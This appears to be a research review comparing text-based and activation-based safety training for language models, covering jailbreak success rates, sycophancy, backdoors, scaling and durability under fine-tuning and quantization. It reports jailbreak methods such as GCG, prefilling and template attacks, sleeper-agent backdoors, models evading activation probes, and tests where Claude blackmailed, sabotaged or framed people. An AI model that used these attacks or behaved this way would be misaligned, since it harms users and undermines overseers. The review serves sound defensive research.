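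The two versions also changed the models differently. On Gemma 3 4B, text training reduced sycophancy even though it moved the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts further apart. On Gemini, using both versions gave a higher average ASR than text training alone (6.6% compared with 5.7%), so the result offers no evidence that each supplied something the other lacked. The team suspects that the gradient from the text loss overwhelmed the gradient from the other loss.

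The source of the training answers mattered for sycophancy. Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The text version avoids this by training each model on answers it wrote itself.

### A second test with different results

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two more internal targets, the activations inside the feed-forward networks and the attention weights. These results are averages over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The second column shows how much of a user's influence on the model's multiple-choice answers remained after training. The third column uses a set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic, on which 50% would mean no sycophancy.

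| What training matches | User's influence remaining | Sycophancy on Anthropic's questions | ASR, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Output text | 78% | 78% | 36% |
| Residual stream | 4% | 80% | – |
| Feed-forward activations | 19% | 84% | 37% |
| Attention weights | 1.9% | 84% | 27% |

Here, training on internal targets nearly eliminated sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, while training on text barely reduced it. The advantage disappeared on Anthropic's questions, so the models trained on internal targets may have learned a narrow fix. Matching attention weights also lowered the average attack success rate, but the effect varied widely: the rate fell from 49% to 24% on Gemma-3-27B but rose from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything.

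Gautam and colleagues' text-training results conflict with the earlier ones from Irpan and colleagues. On Gemma 3 27B, text training cut the ClearHarm ASR from 76.4% to 11.0% in the earlier experiment, but the rate went from 49% to 51% in the later one. Weaker training is a plausible reason. Gautam and colleagues trained a small LoRA for 500 steps, and only 164 of their 400 harmful prompts were usable for this model. Irpan and colleagues trained all the attention weights on 830 to 1,330 examples. The later study therefore shows only that this form of text training failed.

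Training on text did better on failures that unfold over a whole response or conversation. A prefilling attack, which supplies the opening of a harmful answer, raised compliance by 44 percentage points, and text training removed this effect. The feed-forward version also scored zero on this measure, but Gautam and colleagues judged all three internal losses unsuitable for prefilling because these losses barely contributed to training.

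In another test, users rejected Gemma-3-27B's answers up to 20 times in a row, which normally makes its replies increasingly distressed. Text training lowered its average frustration score on mathematics puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but all three internal methods made highly distressed replies more common than before.

This is because matching activations requires a clean counterpart for each token, while training on text requires only a good answer to imitate. A user's opinion is a short addition to an otherwise identical prompt, so nearly every token has a counterpart. After 20 rejections, most of the conversation has none, because the clean prompt contains only the original question.

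This weakness is specific to consistency training. Rerouting also works on activations but doesn't need a clean counterpart, and it stopped nearly all prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B. Training on recovery examples, which are text, did about as well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so neither approach is clearly better against these attacks.

Training on text can also generalize too broadly. After training to stay calm under rejection, Gemma-3-27B complied with 87% of the ClearHarm jailbreaks, up from 49%. It had apparently learned to keep engaging with the user, even when the request was dangerous. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a separate finding that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has.

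### What automated researchers chose

Human researchers usually test methods they developed, which can bias a comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a goal and let them choose the methods. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, wrote training code and tested it on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU and could not use text from a stronger model.

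The agents worked on ten failures, including jailbreaks, deception and power seeking. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. The agents could use activations, but only 24% of the 1,601 methods they proposed included activation steering. More than half used SFT as the main training method, and another 28% used preference training such as DPO. The agents tended to follow whatever dominated the literature on each failure, so their choices don't show that training on text is better.

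A follow-up experiment restricted what the agents could change. It covered only sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, and each row of the table comes from one run of at least 150 proposed methods.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on existing public text | 6.0% |
| SFT on text of their own design | 4.5% |
| The same, with a KL loss for self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

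In self-distillation, the model learns from the token probabilities of another version of itself, such as the same model reading the question without the user's pressure. Adding this loss raised the best result from 4.5% to 18.7%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to the unrestricted result. The objective therefore mattered more than the choice of data, but most of the gain required access to the loss, not to activations.

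Steering appeared in 74% of the unrestricted run's methods. The agents typically steered the model's activations away from sycophancy to make a better teacher, then trained the student on the teacher's probabilities. The unrestricted run finished 7.7 percentage points ahead of the run with self-distillation alone, but that difference could be noise. In a related experiment on the same model and failure, several gaps between set-ups were at least six points, yet repeated runs of one set-up varied by more than any of those gaps.

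The scoring also exaggerates the weakness of SFT. The score is a geometric mean across benchmarks, so closing 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another gives √(40 × 1), or about 6%. SFT closed 37% to 41% of the gap on a test of honest feedback, but only 1.1% to 1.5% on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy. The unrestricted method closed 67.7% and 33.3% respectively. Chen and colleagues didn't run the restricted methods on new benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show which of these gains would generalise.

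Another experiment applied the opposite restriction to a much more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the checkpoint's training data. The checkpoint had received some initial safety-related SFT but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 datasets. The best one had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. It brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

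So a small amount of text can do a lot, at least for problems that an audit can measure. The agent used the audit to choose its dataset, which probably makes the result look better than it is, and the audit covers only those ten failures. The experiment had no version that changed activations, so it can't show whether access to internals would have closed the remaining seven-point gap.

Refusals could also have distorted these scores, so the team rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. In a separate run on GLM-4-32B, an open model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed this check. The best method that passed scored 21.6.

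### How far well-chosen text generalises

A comparison with text training also depends heavily on which text the researchers use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, studied this with agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does something harmful to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

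| Added training text | Amount | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning, in similar situations | About 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI declining to misbehave in a situation much like the test, yet the effect was small. For the third row, the team told the model to consider its ethics and values while writing the responses, then removed that instruction before training. These responses showed the same behaviour but also included an explanation of it.

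The last row is the most surprising, because with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, that dataset matched the larger one built from situations similar to the tests. Its conversations look quite different from the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The dataset's quality came mostly from a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

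The advice data also generalised better, producing the best overall score on a broader automated assessment. Training on situations like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on that assessment. Chen and colleagues saw the same failure to generalise when their agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

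Training on text can change a model's behaviour even when the text doesn't demonstrate that behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents also affect what a model learns later. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values when the earlier documents described different principles.

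None of these experiments included an internals-based method, but they show that the choice of training text matters. Two datasets showing the same good behaviour left misalignment rates of 15% and 3%. An internals-based method that beats one refusal dataset may therefore have beaten only a poorly chosen one. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues used refusals that Llama-2 generated when instructed to refuse, and better-written ones might have narrowed LAT's lead.

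### When nobody can write the examples

Training on text can remove a trigger that the developer knows about. After inoculation prompting, restoring the training prompt can bring the misbehaviour back. Gautam and colleagues found that three models fine-tuned on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. They then trained each model to give its normal answers even with that prompt present. Training on at most 200 examples brought the rate close to zero, and paraphrases of the prompt triggered misaligned answers at most 3% of the time.

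A developer can't write such examples for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor experiments are therefore some of the best evidence that access to activations helps. Adding LAT to DPO helped a great deal with the same text and starting models, although LAT again used more computation. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against text attacks strengthened a "sleeper agent" backdoor.

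An adaptive attacker creates a similar problem by searching for inputs that the developer didn't foresee. In *Heads of Security*, attention gates resisted such an attacker far better than SecAlign did, although both methods used the same starting model and preference pairs. The gates change the architecture, not the activation loss, so this result is stronger evidence for deeper access in general than for circuit breaking or LAT.

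It is harder still when nobody knows what the bad behaviour will be. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation. Yet *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Chen and colleagues note that their automated researchers can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, because they have no score to improve.

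Most internals-based methods, including rerouting, targeted LAT and steering, need someone to specify the bad behaviour first. Untargeted LAT doesn't, but its results against backdoors were mixed.

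## Do results from small open models hold at frontier scale?

Published tests of circuit breaking and latent adversarial training (LAT) stop at 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether either method works at frontier scale. For comparison, the largest K2 model has 375 billion parameters, and companies such as Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their best models. Tests of some other methods have used larger models, with mixed results.

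### The largest tests so far

The table gives the largest model in the main published tests of each method.

| Method | Largest model | Date | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that protects the first tokens | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2024 | Qi and colleagues |
| Unlearning with SAM | Zephyr, 7 billion | 2025 | Fan and colleagues |
| MONA | Gemini 1.5 Flash, size undisclosed | 2025 | Farquhar and colleagues |
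| Representation rerouting | Llama 3, 8 billion | 2024 | Zou and colleagues |
| LAT | Llama 3, 8 billion | 2024 | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Activation consistency training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, size undisclosed | October 2025 | Irpan and colleagues |
| Preventative steering and CAFT | An open model, 70 billion | 2026 | Riché and colleagues |
| Gradient routing in pretraining | A model trained for the study, 5 billion | July 2026 | Roland and colleagues |
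| Gradient routing in post-training | Qwen3, 32 billion | 2026 | Ward and colleagues |
| ASIDE | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 2026 | *Heads of Security* |
| Attention gates | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2026 | *Heads of Security* |
| Built-in concepts | Steerling, 8 billion | 2026 | Madsen and colleagues |

Only two rows involve a commercial model. One is MONA, which changes which rewards count towards each action. The other is activation consistency training, which trains on activations and did much worse than text training against jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It removed 23% of successful jailbreaks on Gemini, compared with 69% on Gemma 2 2B, 81% on Gemma 2 27B, 18% on Gemma 3 4B and 26% on Gemma 3 27B. Size alone probably doesn't explain the weak Gemini result, because the larger Gemma model did better in both generations, and results differed far more between generations than between sizes.

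Researchers have tested text training on stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Text methods can also fail to carry over to other model sizes. Inoculation midtraining worked on a 120-billion-parameter model but not reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion. In contrast, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the automated researchers' best methods stayed effective on models up to 4.7 times larger.

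### How robustness changes with size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive study of this question. They attacked Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, increasing the size more than fiftyfold made the attack more successful.

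Size helped more consistently when safety-trained Qwen models had to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from each training example, which they also observed when they trained classifiers on the attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

They also compared the attacker's and defender's spending. Suppose the computation A that an attacker needs for a fixed success rate grows with the defender's training computation D as

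A ∝ Dˢ

If s is 0.5, quadrupling the defender's compute only doubles the compute the attacker needs. On the spam task, s was below 1 at every size tested, so the attacker had the advantage. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest it could eventually disappear, but this extrapolates well beyond 12 billion parameters.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the cost of an attack in trillions of arithmetic operations. The template attack puts the request into ready-made jailbreaks. These are the results for Qwen2.5, with up to ten attempts per request:

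| Model size | GCG, cost to reach 50% success | GCG, ASR | Templates, cost to reach 50% success | Templates, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

Most of the twentyfold rise in the compute GCG needs comes from running a bigger model, not from greater robustness. One pass through a model takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens, so each step against the largest model takes about 14 times as much compute as against the smallest. An attacker can also search for a string on one model and use it on another. Strings transferred this way broke Qwen3-8B 15% of the time.

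*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven small models and found a negative correlation between size and attack success rate (−0.64), but it was not statistically significant. Attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 62.0% of the time, twice the rate for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so how a developer trains a model can matter more than its size.

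Neither Howe and colleagues nor Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an internals-based defence. The best scaling evidence for such a method is for gradient routing. Roland and colleagues tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that larger models lost more of the removed subjects, relative to ordinary training. Shilov and colleagues found that with selective gradient masking, leakage from unlabelled text fell as models grew, even though the number of removable neurons and attention heads stayed fixed and was therefore a smaller share of the model.

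Shilov and colleagues also suggest why filtering might get harder with scale. Earlier research on data poisoning found that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Larger models train on more text, so a filter that misses 1% of harmful documents lets more of them through. If the same pattern holds for hazardous knowledge, a filter would have to become more accurate to give the same protection. However, their largest model had only 254 million parameters, and they call their results a proof of concept. Biology made up almost 4% of their training text, probably more than hazardous material does in a real dataset.

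### What could change in a larger model

Layer choice matters in small models. He et al. found that LAT worked best when it avoided the very late layers. When Irpan et al. copied clean activations into one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the model resisted sycophancy 65% of the time, compared with 86% when they copied them into every layer. Finding the right layers may get harder with scale, but this is conjecture. Rerouting trained on layers 10 and 20 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B. The same relative depths in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B would be layers 25 and 50, but using them is a guess. Training every layer avoids the choice, and Irpan et al. found that a single weight for the activation loss, 10⁻⁴, worked well across their model sizes.

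Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, uses two of eight. Suppose a router gives three experts scores of 2.0, 1.1 and 1.0 and uses the top two. Raising the last score by 0.2 replaces the second expert with the third, so a small change in activations can cause a sudden change in the output. This could make LAT's search less reliable, but this too is conjecture. Experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, both mixture-of-experts models, show that researchers can train activations and attention gates in such models, but neither experiment isolated the effect of routing.

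The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are also unlikely to serve as ready-made removable modules. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) notes that Mixtral's developers found the choice of expert often follows syntax more than subject. Deleting an expert would therefore not cleanly remove a subject such as virology. Roland and colleagues' modules avoid this problem because data labels, not a learned router, determine which module trains on which text. Shilov and colleagues list the lack of a mixture-of-experts test as a limitation of their work.

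Circuit breaking with its original settings made an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model more vulnerable on average, which is direct evidence of a problem with long reasoning. Irpan and colleagues turned reasoning off when they tested Gemini, so it is still unknown whether their method works with long reasoning at larger scale.

Access to activations may also become more valuable as models get stronger. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When more of the reasoning stays inside the model, a method that trains on written reasoning has less of it to train on.

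**Tool use over many steps.** Some of the evidence on architectural changes is discouraging. Attention gates nearly halved the share of AgentDyn tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed, and ASIDE almost stopped GPT-OSS-20B from using tools. For steering and LAT, the worry is mostly conjecture. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind judged in late 2025 that most of their field's methods work poorly on large models, agents and long reasoning. They were judging techniques for understanding models, and methods that only need a rough direction to train on may do better.

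**More reinforcement learning**

Ehghaghi and colleagues followed Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, through its post-training, which ends with RL on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Attack | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO | ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31% | 52% | 54% |
| PAIR | 42% | 75% | 79% |
| Templates | 50% | 67% | 90% |

Later training can thus undo much of the safety that SFT provides, although DPO did more damage than RL for two of the three attacks. On a different model, Qwen3-4B, RL aimed at safety lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Frontier developers run far more RL than Tulu's developers did, and these experiments don't show whether an internals-based defence would hold up any better.

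### What companies have disclosed

The clearest commercial use of circuit breaking is Cygnet, which combines rerouting with other controls. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* describes a model built on Llama-3-8B that customers can use through a paid service or run on their own machines. It can call tools, and the company says it matches or exceeds the original Llama's performance. Cygnet shows that circuit breaking can be used in a commercial product, but an 8-billion-parameter model provides little evidence about larger ones.

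Open competitions have added limited evidence. From March to April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models acting as agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) reports attack success rates from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 6.49% for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-405B, almost six times larger, did only slightly better at 5.89%. Cygnet is not among the 15 models that Gray Swan named, and the other seven remained anonymous at their developers' request, so the results can't show how a model with circuit breaking compares with the rest.

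Frontier companies say much more about reading activations than about training on them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes, then uses AI reviewers and investigators, and ends with a human response. Anthropic has translated activations into text to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic has also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce such awareness during testing, which Google DeepMind's team discusses in *A Pragmatic Vision for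 Interpretability*.

These uses suggest that developers can still interpret and steer activations in frontier models, but they don't show that training can change those activations in a way that withstands attack.

According to Lindsey's update, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how a model works, which has proved difficult. It now favours research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that the model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic has based production monitors on it, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team focuses on understanding and monitoring models, not on new losses for their activations.

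Google DeepMind has publicly gone further by training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its activations, but as a research experiment. Irpan and colleagues concluded that the text version of this training could simplify training pipelines. Developers also have a reason not to train a model against the probes that monitor it, because the model may learn to evade them.

A lab's silence about these methods is weak evidence that it doesn't use them, because companies keep much of their training secret. Even Gray Swan's page for Cygnet mentions only "state-of-the-art techniques" and doesn't name circuit breaking, which its researchers helped invent.

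### An experiment that would settle it

A developer with its own base models could test rerouting and LAT directly. It would need models with about 8, 70 and 400 billion parameters, trained with the same recipe. If the largest is a mixture-of-experts model, the developer should add a small one too, to separate the effect of routing from that of size. The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Make three copies of each model. Give one no added defence, train one on refusals and recovery examples, and train one with the internals-based method on the same prompts and answers.
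2. Give the text version any computation it has left over, to spend on more varied examples.
3. Choose the layers and other settings on the smallest model and scale them by a fixed rule. Then repeat the test with equal tuning at each size, to distinguish a method that fails from settings that don't transfer.
4. Put every copy through the same long RL on reasoning and tool use, and test it before and after.
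5. Adjust the defended copies until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, say 5%. Let an independent team that knows each defence attack them with equal computing power.

A suitable measure of success at each size is

R = C_internals / C_text

where C is the computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of the harmful requests. Both copies have the same number of parameters, so the cost of running a larger model largely cancels out. Values of 3, 3 and 3 across the three sizes would mean that the advantage holds, while 3, 2 and 1 would mean that it disappears. A reasonable standard for success would be an R of at least 2 at every size, with no clear decline. If the attacks never succeed half the time, the team could use a lower threshold.

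If the test uses 400 requests and the ASR is near 10%, each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 4 points between two copies could be due to chance. Repeating each training run at least three times would show how much the results vary between runs. Most of the cost would come from the RL and the attacks rather than the rerouting.

Gradient routing in pretraining needs a separate test because it can't start from a finished model. Researchers could extend Roland and colleagues' comparison to models with 15 and 50 billion parameters, with half the labels missing and several runs per method. They would measure how much hazardous text an attacker needs to restore the removed knowledge, and compare that with the amount needed for a model of equal general ability trained on filtered data.

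## Do the effects survive later training and compression?

Developers usually change a model again after a safety step. The K2 Team, for example, merged five specialist models after RL and then ran SFT, and many companies store the finished weights at lower precision. Each stage preserves only what its own objective measures. The loss used to train a model on mathematics has no term for refusals, so that training can weaken them without raising the loss.

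Running the safety step last would avoid much of the problem, but some methods don't allow it. Developers have to filter or route data while the model is learning from it, and preventative steering works only during the fine-tuning whose side effects it is meant to prevent. Even when the safety step does run last, anyone who downloads the weights can train or compress the model further.

### Behaviour can return while the edit stays

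In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues wrote steering into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then gave them ordinary further training. They changed the matrices W that write to the residual stream:

W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

Here d is a direction of length 1 and a is the strength. With a = 1, this builds the projection used in CAFT permanently into the weights. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the direction. For example, if d is (1, 0) and a is 0.5, an output of (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4).

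The team used the first form to remove refusals and the second to shorten answers. Removing refusals makes a model less safe, so in this experiment a lost effect means refusals came back.

Each edited model then went through one of two full-parameter training runs. The first was SFT on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The second was about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on preference judgements scores each response. The table gives the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts and the average length, in tokens, of brief answers.

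| Model | Refusals: original | Edited | After SFT | After RLHF | Length: original | Edited | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
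| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under SFT and 2% under RLHF. The brevity edit lost 27% under SFT and became slightly stronger under RLHF. Under SFT, the three Llama models kept the whole brevity effect, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen lost 71%, though that was only about 10 tokens. The same SFT raised the average refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%, so the large rise in the edited models was a reversal of the edit's effect.

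Training left the edit itself almost intact. It undid only 0.4% of the change in the weights' strength along d on average, and less than 2% in every run. Training moved the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. But where the team had removed the direction completely, the new weights along d were nearly at right angles to the old ones (average cosine 0.071).

A simplified example shows how later training can restore a behaviour without reversing the edit that removed it. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of 100 weights reaches 1. At first, one weight is 1 and the other 99 are 0. The edit sets the first weight to 0, so the model stops refusing. All 100 weights have the same gradient, so training on refusals raises them equally. When each reaches 0.01, the model refuses again, but the edited weight has recovered only 1% of its old value.

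Glass and colleagues did not trace the real pathways. They suspect that the recovered refusals no longer depend on d, in which case repeating the edit would not remove them, but they did not test this. Finding the edit in the weights therefore does not show that the model still behaves as intended.

The two runs used different data, and the learning rate was ten times as high for SFT, so the gap between 69% and 2% doesn't show that RLHF itself weakens an edit less than SFT does. The SFT data also included refusals for the model to imitate, about 260 at the estimated rate. RLHF only gave harmful answers low scores, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals for the reward to reinforce. The results fit the idea that an edit fades when the training data contradict it, but the team did not test this directly by varying the share of refusals.

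### When the later training is hostile

An attacker with the weights can choose data that oppose the safety training as strongly as possible. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined what happens to defences against harmful fine-tuning when the attacker simply carries on. They tested six defences on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Vaccine trains refusals while perturbing the activations, much as LAT does.
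- VAA perturbs the weights and concentrates on the safety examples that the model handles worst.
- The SAM-based unlearning method looks for flat regions of the loss.
- Booster simulates a harmful training step and penalises the progress it makes.
- CTRAP also simulates a harmful step, but trains the model so that the step ruins its general ability.
- SDD uses data alone, training the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

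The team scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers to 1,000 harmful requests were, and also tracked general ability. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In the harshest setting on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

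VAA on Zephyr-7B was the exception, never exceeding 0.069. But that model was much less capable at release, with 42.5% accuracy compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. In some other runs, the attack made the model harmful but also less capable. For example, VAA on Qwen3-8B ended at 0.241, and its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that each of these defences protects only against a limited model of the attacker, such as a perturbation of bounded size or a short simulated attack, and that longer training takes the weights beyond those limits. The experiment had one run per setting and did not include representation rerouting or standard LAT, but it does show that neither access to activations nor a data-only design was enough to make a defence last.

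Most customers who fine-tune a model aren't trying to break it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared deliberate relearning of the removed knowledge with fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as mathematics. It tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, including four that work on activations: RMU, rerouting, RMU with LAT, and TAR, which trains against simulated tampering. Relearning weakened the unlearning more than unrelated fine-tuning did.

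Among methods without special protection, those that change only the outputs generally resisted relearning better than those that change the model's internals. Unrelated fine-tuning could reverse this order. For example, the internals-based method RMU held up better than the output-based method NPO on multiple-choice questions. An internals-based method may therefore suit a provider worried about fine-tuning by ordinary customers better than one worried about attackers. Adding LAT to RMU did not consistently improve results. TAR was more durable but made the model worse at open-ended tasks.

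This advantage under harmless fine-tuning isn't universal, since O'Brien and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking.

### A data-only baseline for reasoning training

The most relevant test for a modern pipeline is whether an effect lasts through reasoning training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this with a data-only method on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy received about 340 million tokens of fictional documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action, a second received documents in which they choose the misaligned one, and a third received neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

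The copies still differed slightly, in the expected order, on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook and disappeared on most of the chat tests. The copies trained on the two groups of documents scored at least as high as the third copy on every chat test, so the subject of the documents may have mattered more than whether their AI characters behaved well. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

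The effect on agents may be missing because RL erased it, or because the documents never influenced behaviour in situations so unlike their own. The team also tried only one kind of document. Kutasov and colleagues got much larger effects from other texts, though they were not running this test. OpenAI's study had no internals-based version, but a useful standard for one would be a measurable difference on agent tasks after the same kind of RL.

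### Rounding can bring back forgotten knowledge

Quantization can erase small changes to the weights, even though it uses no training data that could oppose a behaviour. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and 4-bit storage allows only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are about 16 times finer, so the two values stay distinct.

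*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found this pattern in practice, with little recovery at 8 bits and a great deal at 4. The methods it tested included two internals-based ones, RMU and RMU with LAT. The benchmark uses a model trained on the Harry Potter books, then applies unlearning meant to remove them. Fan and colleagues later ran RMU and NPO on the same benchmark. The scores below measure how well the model answers questions about the books and about related material it should retain. Before unlearning, the model in the 2024 study scored 59.4 on the books and 66.9 on the related material.

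| Study | Method | Removed material, full precision | Removed material, 4-bit | Kept material, full precision | Kept material, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Catastrophic Failure* | RMU | 0.0 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| *Catastrophic Failure* | RMU with LAT | 0.0 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 37.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | RMU | 24.4 | 8.2 | 59.6 | 25.8 |
| Fan and colleagues | NPO | 2.1 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 48.8 |

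Rounding had opposite effects in two studies of RMU. In the 2024 study, unlearning was so aggressive that the model also lost everything it was supposed to keep, and rounding partly restored both that knowledge and the knowledge meant to be removed. Fan and colleagues used a much milder version, and rounding further damaged both kinds of knowledge. How strongly a developer applies the method may therefore matter as much as which method they choose.

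Fan and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy on hazardous biology, which the model had learned in ordinary pretraining. RMU's accuracy went from 27% to 26% at 4 bits and NPO's stayed at 28%, so a developer who tested only this benchmark would have missed the problem.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that knowledge returned at 4 bits with every gradient-based method it tested, though the gaps were small (0.06 to 0.07). Methods that survived rounding had barely changed the model. To fix this, the paper sets a minimum size for the weight changes so that rounding can't cancel them. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for a flat region where the rounded weights still have a low unlearning loss, which reduces how much knowledge returns under two common 4-bit formats. Both remedies require control over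 the unlearning run, so they have to be applied before compression.

### Refusals after quantization, pruning and merging

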